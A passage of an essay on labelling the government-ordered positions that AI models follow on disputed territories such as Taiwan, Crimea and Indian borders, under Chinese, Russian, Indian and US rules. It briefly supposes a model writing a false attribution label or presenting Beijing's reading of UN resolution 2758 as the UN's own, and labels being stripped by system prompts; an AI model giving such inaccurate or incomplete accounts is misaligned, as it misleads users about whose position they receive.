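If nobody can decide for everyone, a model could at least tell users whose decision it follows. Our travel assistant might answer, "According to the government of the People's Republic of China, Taiwan is a Chinese province. The developer trained this model to follow that position." The customer could discount the answer or look for another. The label would be most useful where a government has ordered the position, because users otherwise can't tell whether the answer is a fact or a position the government requires.

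Somebody has to know about a position before it can be labelled. NVIDIA had tested for unwanted bias only in English, so it could hardly have warned Chinese-speaking users that Bolt's answer on Taiwan changes with the script. Inherited positions would often go unlabelled for this reason. Deploying companies can also remove a label with a system prompt, and a model can generate a false one. If a model wrote "I follow Chinese law" and then presented Beijing's reading of resolution 2758 as the UN's own, the second statement would still be inaccurate. Developers would need to publish the positions they know of and the languages they tested so that others could check whether the labels are true.

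The American purchasing order already favours disclosure, since it allows ideological judgements that the user can readily find out about. A company could sell an agency a model that follows the State Department's position on Taiwan, as long as the company didn't hide this.

China's rules would probably allow part of such a label. China has required services to mark AI-generated content since September 2025, so it does not object to labels in general. A model that writes "under China's constitution, Taiwan is part of the country's sacred territory" attributes the claim to an authority and does not contradict the official position. The label would become risky if the model also told the user that Taipei disagrees or that the developer had to give this answer, so a cautious company would leave both out.

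In Russia, a model can state that the constitution lists Crimea as a Russian region, which accurately describes Russian law. The reference answers for the planned assessment, which don't exist yet, will determine whether the model could add that Ukraine and most other states reject the claim and still pass.

India gives developers more discretion over text, where a chatbot can attribute each claim to the government that makes it, than over maps. The map law doesn't appear to prohibit a caption such as "boundaries as shown by the Survey of India", which would tell users whose borders they are looking at, provided that the map shows the official borders.
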